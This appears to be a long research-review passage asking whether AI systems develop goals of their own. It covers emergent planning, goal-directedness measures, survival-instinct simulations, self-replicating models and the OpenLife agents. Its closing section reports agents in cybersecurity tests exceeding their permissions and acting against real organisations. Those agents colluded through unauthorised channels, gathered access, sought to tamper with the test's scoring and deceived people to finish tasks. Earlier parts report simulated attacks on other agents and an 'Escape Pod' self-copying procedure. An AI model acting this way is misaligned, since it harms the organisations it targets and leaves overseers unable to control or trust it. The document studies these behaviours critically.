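Maturana and Varela's definition of autopoiesis seems to allow for patterns in software, but it isn't obvious what components a glider in the Game of Life produces. Barry McMullin of Dublin City University raised this kind of difficulty in The Observer, asking how the theory's distinction between organisation and structure applies to the game. The glider helps to produce the on and off states of the grid's cells, but not the cells themselves, which were there already, so the answer depends on which of these count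 as its components.

Moreno and Mossio's closure of constraints is a stricter test because it concerns parts that channel a flow of matter and energy. The Game of Life has no such flow. A grid cell can turn on without using anything up, so a glider never has to obtain anything to continue. Hamon and colleagues mention Flow Lenia, a version of Lenia that keeps the total amount of matter constant, so patterns have to compete for it. That is closer to a metabolism, though it still has nothing like the energy that a living cell must keep taking in.

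The simulations also differ in where the danger to the system comes from. Egbert's bacterium bursts because a line in the program makes it burst, and a simulated body gets hungry because a programmer wrote an equation that lowers its energy. A programmer could delete either line without changing the rest of the program. The glider's fragility follows from the same rule that makes the glider possible, so a programmer couldn't remove it without changing that rule.

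A glider is therefore a better candidate for real self-production than a simulated animal with an energy level, even though the animal behaves far more like something alive. The glider is still a weak candidate, because it does no work to persist. But a number called "energy" only describes a need, however skilfully the program keeps it up. The program has that need only if something it depends on would break down when the number reached zero.

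## Experiments on trained networks and language-model agents

Researchers chose the rules and set points that governed the simulated bacteria and robots. Developers have less direct control over a trained network. They choose what earns a reward or counts as an error, but the network may develop abilities and behaviors they did not specify. Several recent experiments looked for planning in networks without a built-in planner, and for self-protection in agents that nobody had told to survive.

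### Planning that nobody programmed

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull a box, so one push into a corner can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game by reinforcement learning over 250 million steps of play. The network had no built-in procedure for searching ahead and no separate model of how boxes move, although it repeated its internal calculation three times before each move.

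Bush and colleagues say that a network plans if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result. Because a network might play well from learned habits without planning, they trained probes, which are simple classifiers, on the network's activations, the numbers it computes while choosing a move. For each square of the board, one probe predicted whether a box would later leave that square, and in which direction.

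Drawn as arrows, these predictions traced routes between boxes and targets, growing forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time. In some levels, the routes first followed a shorter path that was blocked, then switched to a longer one. When Bush and colleagues made the network wait five steps before moving, the arrows matched its later behaviour more closely.

A probe can find information that a network never uses, so they also tried changing the plan. They made 200 levels in which the player could take a short path or a long one, and another 200 that offered a box the same choice. The network normally takes the short path. They added the pattern that the probe associates with "the player will never step here" to the network's activations for squares on the short path, and made a similar change to suggest the first step of the long one. Depending on which layer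 they altered, the player took the long path and solved the level in 90 to 99 per cent of cases, and the box took its long path in 56 to 81 per cent. Random patterns of similar size did this in 28 to 34 per cent of cases for the player and 4 to 32 per cent for the box.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out part of the mechanism in a Sokoban network that also had no built-in planner. The network stores future pushes in particular groups of activations, and the connections between these groups encode how each push changes a box's position. The network therefore learned part of a world model without being explicitly trained to do so. Obstacles produce negative values that spread back along a route and erase its last few steps, which lets another route replace it.

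This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can produce planning by itself, at least where planning helps as much as it does in Sokoban. The network's internal layout also matched the squares of the board, which certainly made the plans easier to find and probably easier to learn. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a different type of network and in a simplified Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic network would learn to plan in a generic environment.

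### Looking ahead inside language models

A language model produces one token at a time, but it sometimes prepares for a word well before reaching it. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it. The model's next line ended with "rabbit". The researchers found a representation of "rabbit" that was active before the model wrote that line, and altering this representation changed both the last word and the words leading up to it.

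In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) define latent planning in two parts. In forward planning, an internal representation of a word causes the model to produce that word later. In backward planning, the representation also causes the model to choose earlier words that allow that word to follow. They tested open Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

One test used sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model should write "an" because the word after it will be "accountant". The smallest models always wrote "a". The 14-billion-parameter model usually got "an" right, but did worse when Hanna and Ameisen switched off the features that represented "accountant". Boosting those features in models that had failed made them much more likely to write "an". On a similar test, the smaller models computed the right number but still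 wrote "there are 1 dog", so a failure to compute the answer doesn't explain their mistakes.

The same models planned much less when writing couplets. They settled on a rhyme sound in advance but hardly prepared the line for it. When Hanna and Ameisen altered the representation of the rhyme at the end of the first line, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, compared with a normal success rate of about 60 per cent, but the words before the rhyme fitted the new ending no better than the original words did.

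Other results are mixed. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of implicit planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) could read the coming rhyme from activations at the line break in three model families, more easily in larger models. But when they altered those activations, only Gemma-3-27B changed its rhyme. The other models used the first line's rhyming word directly when they produced the rhyme. Studies that only read information from a network's activations can therefore overstate how much it plans.

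Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary text training does little to encourage planning, because the model always receives the correct preceding words, even when it would have chosen worse ones. In reinforcement learning, the model has to continue from its own earlier choices. This difference fits Butlin's argument about instrumental value, though Hanna and Ameisen didn't test it. The models in all these studies of open systems are also far smaller than the ones companies now sell as agents.

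### Telling a plan from an end

The Sokoban network steers boxes towards targets, so it is goal-directed, and altering its plans alters what it does. But the interventions also show that its plans are easy to separate from its goal. When Bush and colleagues rerouted the player, the network still put every box on a target. It also planned routes when they removed the player from the board, although nothing could then carry out those plans.

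A goal behind a model's individual plans would show up as an outcome that stays the same while the tasks change. A model that aimed to spread its own name, for example, would plan differently for a poem and for a tax return, but it would put its name in both without being asked. Claude's rhyme does not fit this pattern, because Claude prepared "rabbit" in response to the line it had just read, and the word served no purpose after the couplet was finished.

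If many of a model's otherwise unrelated plans were directed at the same outcome, that would be good evidence of a goal that no user had assigned. It wouldn't be enough to show that the goal was the model's own in the biological sense, which also requires self-maintenance.

### Ability and effort

When a model does badly at a task, it may lack the ability, or it may have the ability and not use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate these. They define goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's abilities towards a given goal, and measure it as

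GD = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of ability − random score)

Their tasks involve stacking blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. In one, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure any block as often as it likes, but each reading is off by about 10 per cent on average, so it needs several readings to be sure. Everitt and colleagues first test how well the model measures by asking it only to estimate a block's height. They then simulate the towers it would build if it used that skill fully. The score is the model's actual improvement over random pairs, divided by the improvement in the simulation. If random pairs average 15 cm, the simulated towers 17 cm and the model's own towers 16 cm, it scores 0.5. A model that measures poorly can still score 1 if its towers are as tall as its skill allows.

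Most of the eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic tested in the spring of 2025 scored below 1. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was one step of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. GPT-4o built a specified tower almost perfectly when that was the whole task, but did no better than other models when it also had to work out the arrangement. Conversation length didn't explain the drop.

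The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about each model. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it performed below what its abilities allowed.

These results count against the idea that competence and goal-directedness are the same thing, because models with similar abilities applied them to different degrees. Developers will probably try to make models use their abilities more fully, since a model that stops measuring too early builds worse towers, and customers will see that as a defect. Everitt and colleagues point out that a developer could use their goal-directedness score as a training target.

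The method depends on breaking a task into parts that the model recognises, and on short tasks needing less persistence than long ones. It also measures only how the model pursues the goal in the prompt. A model that developers had trained to give brief answers might stop measuring to keep its answer short, and its low score would then reflect a competing goal more than a lack of one. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that comparing behaviour with ability could in theory deal with some of their counterexamples, such as the cheese-craving stone.

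### Mistakes about the world

A system can also pursue its goal faithfully and fail because it is wrong about where things are. Arghal and colleagues examined this in the open model GPT-OSS-20B, which had to navigate grids of up to 15 by 15 squares. They trained a probe to reconstruct the model's picture of the grid from its activations. The picture was imprecise, with about three-quarters of the squares correct at best, but it placed the model and the goal less than two squares off on average.

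On average, 58 per cent of the model's wrong moves on the real grid would have been right on the reconstructed one. This suggests that many mistakes came from a poor map rather than weak pursuit of the goal. Some of the agreement must be due to chance, because there are only four possible moves and two of them are often equally good. Simple changes to the activations also did not reliably change the model's moves, so the evidence that the model uses this map is weaker than the evidence for the Sokoban plans.

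Another result is harder to explain by a bad map. When Arghal and colleagues removed the locked door but left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards it. When two routes to the goal were equally short, the model usually took the one with a key on it. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it associates keys with progress because its training text included so much about games. An observer who saw only these runs might conclude that the model wanted keys, when it may just have been following a habit learned from that text.

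### Whether failures are consistent

If an AI system pursued a goal that nobody intended, its failures should tend to point in the same direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested how far they do. They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one attempt to the next. Suppose the correct answer is 20. A model that always answers 25 has a squared error of 25, all from bias. A model that answers 15 half the time and 25 the other half has the same squared error, all from variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

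In one study, researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several Qwen3 models science questions, safety questions and real software bugs to fix, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer a model reasoned or acted, the larger the share of its error that came from variance between attempts. Problem difficulty doesn't fully explain this, because even on the same question, attempts that ran longer than usual were less consistent, though about equally accurate.

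Model size had a less clear effect. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their errors were at least as inconsistent as those of smaller models, though that trend was noisy. In a separate test, Hägele and colleagues trained networks to imitate a simple program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks learned to aim for the lowest point faster than they learned to reach it reliably.

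They conclude that when advanced systems fail at complex tasks, the failures will probably look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. I put less weight on this than they do, since neither kind of failure corresponds neatly to having or lacking a goal.

A model that always names Sydney as Australia's capital makes a consistent error without pursuing a goal. A system that pursued one unwanted goal by a different route each time could break different parts of a program, so its errors would look inconsistent.

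The tests also used tasks with known correct answers, where the researchers believe the training objective roughly matched the intended one. They warn that if developers reward the wrong thing, consistent errors could become the dominant kind as models improve. The empty placeholders in the Bun port look like that kind of failure.

Engineers can also reduce inconsistency from outside the model. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several attempts at the same question, variance fell in proportion to the number of attempts. An agent that has already deleted a file can't average over other attempts, but checking work and repairing it may have a similar effect. Sumner's loops checked and repaired work for 11 days, so an erratic model can be part of a system that steers quite steadily.

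### A world with scarce energy

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, gave eight language models control of characters on a 30-by-30 grid. A character uses 1 unit of energy to stand still and 2 to move, and gains 50 from a piece of food. It can also share energy, kill a neighbour to take its energy, or use 150 units to reproduce. The models were given no aim, but they were told that a character dies when its energy runs out, and they were asked for their "thoughts and feelings" at every step.

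In the harshest test, two characters started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. GPT-4o attacked in 83 per cent of trials, and the two Gemini 2.5 models attacked in half. The other three OpenAI models and both Claude models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku gave energy away in 83 per cent of trials.

Another test added the task of collecting treasure to the north within 20 steps. Seven of the eight models always complied when the path was safe. When it led through deadly poison, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku complied in only a third of trials, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still complied every time.

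Masumori and Ikegami describe some of this as evidence of genuine survival instincts. However, they appear to have run only six trials per condition, since every percentage in their results for these two tests is a multiple of one sixth. The poison test is also ambiguous, because the models were told that a character would die soon after stepping on poison but not whether it could reach the treasure first. A model that expected to die on the way would lose nothing by turning back. Masumori and Ikegami also conclude that larger models are more aggressive, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 attacked nobody and walked into the poison every time.

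### Three explanations for self-protection

**Imitation.** People write a lot about hunger, danger and death, and their characters usually try to stay alive. A model that writes a plausible continuation of such a story will make its character do the same. Masumori and Ikegami themselves trace the behaviour to human text.

Self-preservation can be an instrumental goal, since a character that dies can't finish its task. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) follows the argument for instrumental convergence and treats self-preserving behaviour as a side effect of ordinary goal pursuit, which needs no inner will to continue existing.

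**An end of its own.** The model might protect itself for no further reason, as a bacterium arguably does.

An immediate problem with the third explanation is that the model was never in danger. If a character called Agent0 starves, the model that controlled it is unaffected and may also be controlling the character next to it. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) describes a common view that a model can produce many characters, of which the familiar assistant is only one. A survival drive in the model would not obviously lead it to keep Agent0 alive, unless it mistook Agent0 for itself.

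The instrumental explanation doesn't fit the two-character test well either, because nobody had assigned a task that surviving would help complete. A model might have guessed that it was supposed to survive, but then survival would have been the task itself rather than a means to completing it.

Imitation fits more of the results. It can explain why one model killed its neighbour and another fed its neighbour, since human stories include both. It also fits a separate experiment in which characters run by GPT-4o-mini reproduced without being told to. Most reproduced when they had barely more than the 150 units that reproduction used up, which would leave them close to starvation. Food was plentiful, so the risk was modest, but a character concerned mainly with its own survival would have waited.

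Adding one sentence that told the models they were players in a simulation game cut GPT-4o's attack rate from 83 to 17 per cent. It stopped Gemini 2.5 Flash's attacks and made no difference to Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o's drop reflects a real instinct that weakens when nothing is at stake. It could equally mean that the sentence changed the kind of story the model was continuing. With six trials per condition, a drop from five attacks to one is only moderately strong evidence of any effect. If the sentence had no effect, a difference at least that large in either direction would occur about 8 per cent of the time.

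A better experiment would vary the wording and the usefulness of survival separately. The explanations then make different predictions:

| Change | Imitation | Instrumental goal | End of its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the rules but replace "die" and "kill" with neutral terms | Self-protection weakens | No change | No change |
| Set a task that the agent can complete only by running out of energy | Depends on the story | The agent lets its energy run out | The agent protects itself and fails the task |
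| Train the model on text with fewer survival stories | Self-protection weakens | Little change | Depends on where the end came from |

Masumori and Ikegami tried a small part of the first change. They replaced "attack and kill" with "attack" in preliminary runs and saw similar behaviour, but the instructions still said that characters could die.

Nobody seems to have made the last change for this simulation, but *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports a related experiment. Removing discussion of AI from a model's training text reduced its misaligned behaviour, and adding synthetic text about well-behaved AI systems reduced it much more. However, the experiment concerned misalignment in general, and it filtered text about AI, not the much larger body of writing about people trying to survive. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) found that training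 on ordinary written examples can make a model argue for its own continued operation in new conversations, so such arguments are weak evidence of a drive that arose by itself.

Studies of how models respond to replacement or shutdown have the same problem. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) concludes that they can't yet show whether a model's behavior comes from an instrumental goal or from role-play or other effects of the scenario.

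Later simulations model the resources needed to stay active more realistically. In *The Energy Society* (2026), an agent uses up its budget by generating tokens, so thinking at length shortens the time it can stay active. The paper states that "survival" is only an analogy. *OpenLife* (2026), which cites Masumori and Ikegami's result, applies a similar budget to agents on the open internet.

Imitation best explains the 2025 results, but it isn't especially reassuring. An agent with real tools could do damage while continuing a story about survival. Imitated behaviour might be easier to change than a drive, since one sentence was apparently enough to change GPT-4o's behaviour, but that sensitivity would also make it harder to predict.

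### Language models that reproduce

Organisms also reproduce, and some accounts trace their goals to the natural selection that follows. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) asked whether a language model can reproduce too. Copying a model's file is a kind of reproduction, but the copies are identical, so selection cannot act on them. Hintze therefore tested methods that allow inherited differences.

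| Method | What the offspring inherits | Where differences come from | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the file | All the parameters | Nowhere | Reproduces but can't evolve |
| Train a new model from a text | The text | Errors in reproducing the text | Improves under selection |
| Copy and alter the parameters | The altered parameters | Random changes | Dies out, stops changing or stalls |
| Teach a new model | The text and some of the parent's knowledge | Errors in reproducing the text | Copies the text well and the knowledge poorly |

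In the main experiments, the inherited text, or genome, is a short program that builds a new model and trains it from scratch to output the same text. That output then produces the next generation. With a model of about 1.2 million parameters, 14 or 15 of every 20 outputs were exact copies. The errors in the rest were all fatal, because nearly any change breaks a program. When Hintze added comments that the program ignores, a harmless error in one of them passed to all 20 offspring of the model that carried it.

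Selection then improved a deliberately poor copier. In a population of 100, the share of exact copies rose from 5.5 to 92 per cent over 16 generations, mostly because of two mutations. In another lineage, the text included a table of 64 letters that controlled play in a simple game of catching small blocks and avoiding large ones. Hintze selected for success at the game, and after 107 steps the table produced perfect play. Material that was not under selection decayed. A lineage that carried 100 facts answered all the questions about them at the start, but only 84 after 300 steps.

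Altering the parameters directly worked badly. Most changes that affected the program broke it, and no population came close to perfect play. Twelve populations survived by accident when a mutation turned off the line of code that made further mutations. They copied themselves exactly from then on and stopped evolving.

Hintze also tried the teaching method with Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. After training on 2 billion tokens of its parent's output, the offspring copied the genome almost perfectly but recovered only about a third of its parent's advantage over guessing on standard tests. Making this one offspring took about two days on a rented processor, so a population of good copies would be far too expensive for now.

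The models relied a good deal on people and other software. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the original genomes and ran the experiments under Hintze's direction, and Qwen3-0.6B needed extra training before it could output its genome. A surrounding program, which Hintze calls the box, ran each genome, prompted each model for its output and provided the computing. Hintze compares the box to the physics and chemistry that every cell relies on, and to the host cell that a virus needs. The comparison is fair when asking whether these models can evolve. It is less helpful when asking whether they produce themselves, because a cell makes and repairs the machinery that reads its genes, while these models have no part in maintaining the box.

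The replicators also show that a system can reproduce without steering towards reproduction. Each model outputs a text it has memorised, and would still output it if the box stopped running the text. On a selected-effects account, the text might still have the function of making copies, but the model has no mechanism for finding another way to make a copy when the usual one fails.

In an early trial, Hintze selected parents by how few resources they used to reproduce. A mutant that barely trained its model filled 99 of the 100 parent slots. Its offspring couldn't reproduce, and the population went extinct one generation later.

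## Observations of AI agents in use

Deployed language-model agents can do far more than the models in Hintze's box or the characters on Masumori and Ikegami's grid. They publish software, spend money and write to strangers, and they sometimes run for weeks. To tell whether such an agent has a goal of its own, it helps to ask who set the goal, who judged success and what made the activity stop.

### The Bun port

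For the 11-day translation of Bun's 535,000 lines of code to Rust, the answer to all three questions is mostly Jarred Sumner, the one engineer supervising it. He wanted the port because Bun kept leaking memory and sometimes crashed, and Rust's compiler rejects many of the mistakes that cause these problems. He spent about three hours working out with Claude how to match patterns in the two languages, tried the method on three files, and then started the loops on all 1,448.

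Copies of Claude that shared a set of files were interfering with one another within about two minutes, because some ran commands that set aside or erased unfinished work. Sumner had the loops' instructions changed to forbid those commands. Each copy was pursuing its own small task, and the scaffold had to be changed before their work could combine into a port.

The loops measured success by Bun's test suite, which contains over a million checks. Sumner also confirmed that the tests were really running, and read a lot of the old and new code side by side. The port passed the tests, but they were only a stand-in for what Bun's users needed, and it still introduced 19 known faults. In one, Claude had left in a placeholder number that cut the file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded the new limit.

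Each loop in Sumner's sketch stops when its task list is empty. The port ended when every test had passed on all six platforms and Sumner merged the result. Nothing in the account suggests that any copy of Claude tried to keep running or find more work. Sumner works for Claude's developer and wasn't looking for such behaviour, so this is weak evidence that it never happened. But the port is strong evidence that a system can be highly competent with a goal that somebody else sets, checks and ends.

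### Six agents that had to pay their way

The port used about $165,000 worth of computing at list prices, and Claude didn't have to earn any of it. In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Ikegami and three colleagues tried nearly the opposite. They gave six language-model agents no fixed task, connected them to the open internet, and charged them for staying active. The published results cover about twelve weeks, up to mid-June 2026.

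The researchers built the agents on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to messaging services and other tools. A scheduler called the heartbeat wakes each agent at intervals. The model keeps no memory between sessions, so the software gives it text files each time the agent wakes. One of these files, named SOUL, contains the agent's description of itself, which the agent can rewrite.

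The researchers added several background processes and a long-term memory in which a language model judges how strongly two items are related. One process lists what the agent could do next, another prompts it with a reflective question, and another builds tools it lacks. A language model assesses in words how things went, without a numerical reward, and recurring lessons go into a file about how to act. Two agents ran on Claude, two on Gemini, one on GPT and one on the smaller model Gemma.

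Every call to the model reduced an agent's budget, and running out counted as death. None of the agents earned enough to survive on its starting $600, so from 9 May the researchers paid an allowance of $15 a day. The first independent income came on day 85, when a stranger paid $5 for a book of essays that an agent named sami had compiled and put on sale. Sami discovered the sale about a day later. It would have needed to sell three copies a day to replace the allowance.

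The researchers blame the failure partly on the agents' software, which wasn't yet good enough for sustained work without an assigned task. They also blame the many websites that require a phone number or a test meant to keep programs out. A person who had to earn $15 a day online with no identity documents or phone might also struggle.

The budget was meant to make persistence matter to the agents as it matters to an organism. But when the money ran out, the people who had made the rule changed it. Like any computing bill, the budget put the agents' access to machines at risk, rather than an internal organisation that would decay without upkeep, as an organism's does. The researchers don't claim that the agents produced themselves or achieved operational closure.

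### Behaviour that looked like self-maintenance

Some episodes look like attempts to persist. Early in the project, the heartbeat woke an agent every five minutes, and dozens of wakings each night used up most of its daily budget. After the researchers lengthened the interval, the agent named itself sami and rewrote its SOUL file as a greeting to the next self that would wake and read it. The researchers take this as evidence that a threat to an agent's persistence can change how it describes itself.

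This episode is weaker evidence of self-maintenance, because the researchers fixed the problem and the agent changed only its self-description. A bacterium in a similar position would have had to use less energy or find more. The researchers later let the agents set their own heartbeat intervals, which at least made such a response possible.

The agents also worked together to develop a system for vouching for one another and a procedure called Escape Pod, which requires the group to agree that an agent's host machine has failed before an encrypted copy of the agent may move elsewhere. Escape Pod is a more promising case because it concerns the agents' means of staying in operation. But people have written many stories about artificial minds escaping failing machines, and from late April the agents' instructions described them as artificial life. A model playing that part might design such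 a procedure whether or not it had any stake in escaping.

Over time, the agents became easier to tell apart by what they wrote when nobody had messaged them. The researchers measured this by converting the text into numerical representations of its content and checking how well each agent's text clustered. The separation between agents was near zero in early April, peaked in mid-May and then stayed well above its starting level. It remained near zero in the agents' chat with one another.

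The researchers call this individuation, but the 2009 account of agency requires a different kind of individuality, in which a system makes its own boundary. Memory alone might explain the individuation. An agent that happens to write about music one week will find music in its files the next week and probably write about it again. Uro, which has composed more than a thousand pieces, may have developed this way. Since sami and uro ran on the same version of Claude, comparing just those two would show how much the agents' histories mattered apart from differences between models.

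### What changed when the instructions changed

For the first few weeks, the agents did little except respond to messages. OpenClaw's standard instructions described the agent as a personal assistant, encouraged it to stay silent when idle, stated "You have no independent goals", and prohibited self-preservation and seeking resources or power. In late April, the researchers removed all this and told the agents that they were artificial life living in the real world. The researchers also replaced the labels "Assistant" and "User" with "Self" and "Other" in the transcripts that the agents read. The agents then acted on their own initiative much more often.

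This could be a natural drive that appeared once the researchers stopped suppressing it, or the models may simply have followed their instructions both times. A model's behavior tends to match the description it is given, whether that is an assistant without goals or a living thing. The researchers acknowledge that they can't cleanly separate emergence from the effect of the new description. They also made other changes during the same weeks and hadn't hidden the project's purpose from the agents, who sometimes discussed it.

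An experiment could separate removing the ban from supplying the new role. It would need four groups of otherwise identical agents:

| | Described as an assistant | Described as artificial life |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on independent goals kept | Original instructions | New role only |
| Ban removed | No ban, same role | Both changes, as in OpenLife |

If self-started activity increased only with the new role, the agents were probably playing a part. If removing the ban alone increased it, the ban would have been suppressing some tendency in the models to start things. That tendency might still have nothing to do with staying in operation. For example, an agent that wrote more poems would count as more active but run out of money sooner.

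The researchers counted a chat message as a reaction if somebody had posted in the previous 15 minutes, and as spontaneous otherwise. A "spontaneous" message may still have an outside cause, because the heartbeat keeps waking the agent. *Form Without Function* (2026), which examines other OpenClaw agents, describes the heartbeat as a scheduler that runs a checklist, every 30 minutes by default, and reports that whatever is on the list gets done.

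The measure also depends on how busy the chat is. If other participants post at random eight times an hour on average, about 14 per cent of an agent's messages will happen to follow a 15-minute silence. If they post twice an hour, about 61 per cent will, even if the agent behaves as before. This is unlikely to explain the steep rise after the instructions changed. But the allowance introduced on 9 May also capped the agents' spending, and total messages fell, so the quieter chat could partly explain why the spontaneous share stayed high.

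### Solving problems and finding them

The researchers found that the agents were markedly worse at finding and solving problems that mattered to their own survival than at solving assigned problems. The same kinds of model could write software or build a game on request, but when left to themselves they didn't reliably notice and deal with threats to their budgets.

The agents were also easily diverted. Sami built a game largely because a stranger on a forum had asked for one. Another agent, liv, used an access key from an unsolicited email to run a command before checking who had sent the email. The agents did learn from this, and later began recording how far they trusted each contact. Still, a system that firmly pursues its own continuation should be harder to divert than they were.

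These models applied their skills less readily to staying active than to a stranger's request. This is some evidence against the idea that competence brings a survival drive with it, since such a drive should have made them at least as ready to work at staying active. It fits the view that developers train models on assigned tasks and that the resulting skill depends on somebody supplying the task.

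However, the comparison isn't a fair test of motivation, because earning a living online may be harder than the tasks that people assigned. A better test would explicitly tell some agents to earn $15 a day and leave others to discover that they needed to, with the same tools and starting money. If both groups failed equally, the obstacle would be the difficulty of earning money. If the first group did much better, the models would have been able to earn the money but not done so without being told to.

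The researchers suggest adding an upper layer that sets goals and passes concrete tasks to the part that solves them well. That might well produce an agent that supports itself, but engineers would have had to add the pursuit of survival to an already competent system, which is nearly the opposite of survival goals emerging from competence.

### Agents that exceeded their permissions

In the summer of 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed that AI agents taking cybersecurity tests had gone beyond what the testers permitted and acted against real people or organisations. AISI's *Incident Report*, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) all note that the models ran without some of the safeguards in customers' versions.

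AISI concludes that the agents in these cases acted to complete the task they had been set, not for ends of their own, although nobody had asked for the behaviour. Some had wrongly inferred from a faulty prompt that they couldn't solve the task within the rules, though others went outside them even when they had what they needed. Anthropic likewise found no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and says its models mostly believed, falsely, that the systems they reached were part of the exercise.

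The absence of such evidence offers limited reassurance, because every agent in these tests had an assigned goal, and the tests could not reveal a goal of the agent's own when it led to the same actions.

OpenAI's account is the hardest to explain as agents pursuing their assigned tasks too zealously. Its agents found ways to communicate without permission and took on goals from one another. Some stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began acquiring access and information that might be useful to the group.

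*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises a separate inquiry by two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research. The agents' most common stated reason for joining the attack was to learn how the test was scored so that they could trick or tamper with the scoring. Some risked failing their tasks by crashing the programs they were supposed to exploit, hoping that easier versions would load. Others ended their own runs to get information for the group.

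An agent that ends its own run for others has adopted a goal from outside, through messages from other agents. It isn't displaying a survival instinct or straightforwardly pursuing its assigned task. OpenAI thinks the unauthorised communication began as an extension of training in which agents were supposed to work together. If so, the agents were too willing to accept assignments, including some from sources with no authority to give them.

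Some agents also carried on for days after they had found the answer that the test asked for. According to OpenAI, they had read about the test and concluded that the scoring would also check how they had found the answer. The version they were taking didn't check this. They were still trying to pass the test, even though their persistence looks like a sign of some further goal.

Together, the disclosures are better evidence that agents pursued assigned goals too far than that they had goals of their own. METR (2026) had reached a compatible conclusion before the July incidents. It found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overreached to finish or appear to finish, but it reported no known egregious actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios.

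The agents may still have had goals beyond those in their instructions. Fourie treats the deception that AISI reported as anecdotal evidence of instrumental goals, but doesn't count the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents as direct evidence of them. That seems too cautious in OpenAI's case, because gathering access that may prove useful later is close to a textbook example of an instrumental goal, even when the goal it serves belongs to a group.

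None of the three institutions reports an agent that kept gathering access after testers had withdrawn its task and cut it off from other agents. Such a case would be much harder to explain.

### What observation without controls can't establish

Observers of agents in use can't always tell whether a person was behind the behaviour. In January 2026, a forum called Moltbook opened for AI agents, many of them running on OpenClaw, but flaws in the site also let people post as any agent. Posts soon appeared in which agents discussed their consciousness, founded a religion and declared humanity obsolete, and many people took these as signs of emergent machine intelligence.

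Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used the heartbeat to estimate how much of this came from people. An agent on a schedule should post at regular intervals, while one prompted by a person will post at irregular ones. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by the average gap. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give a score of about 0.2. Gaps of 15 minutes, 12 hours, 45 minutes and 3 hours have the same average but give a score of about 1.2.

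Of the 9,838 agents with enough posts to classify, Li classed 15.3 per cent as autonomous (scores below 0.5) and 54.8 per cent as human-influenced (scores above 1). None of the six viral phenomena Li traced started with a clearly autonomous agent.

The method is clever but indirect. An agent might post irregularly because it only occasionally finds something to answer. Li acknowledges that a person can also write instructions that make an agent post propaganda exactly on schedule. So regular timing is evidence that nobody prompted a particular post, but not that the agent chose what to say.

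OpenLife's researchers kept much better records and did not direct the agents' daily behaviour. The researchers still created accounts, repaired failures and added tools, often at the agents' request. An observer can describe what the agents and people achieved together, but can't tell from a single deployment that kept changing what the agents would have done without help.

Uncontrolled observation is also an unreliable way to estimate how often something happens. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that six, or about one in 23,500, were involved in its three incidents. This fraction isn't the probability that a model will overstep, because many of the other runs may have given it no opportunity. OpenAI found in a later test that its models' tendency to compromise computer systems could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the software and instructions of its public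 product. A rate measured in one setting may therefore be a very poor estimate of the rate in another.

Anthropic's incidents don't show whether newer models are better at respecting limits. The oldest of the three models continued after recognising that its target was real, while the newest stopped, but the models faced different scenarios, and Anthropic warns that the incidents weren't a controlled comparison. A proper test would put both models in the same contained scenario many times and give them, at the same point, the same evidence that the target was real.
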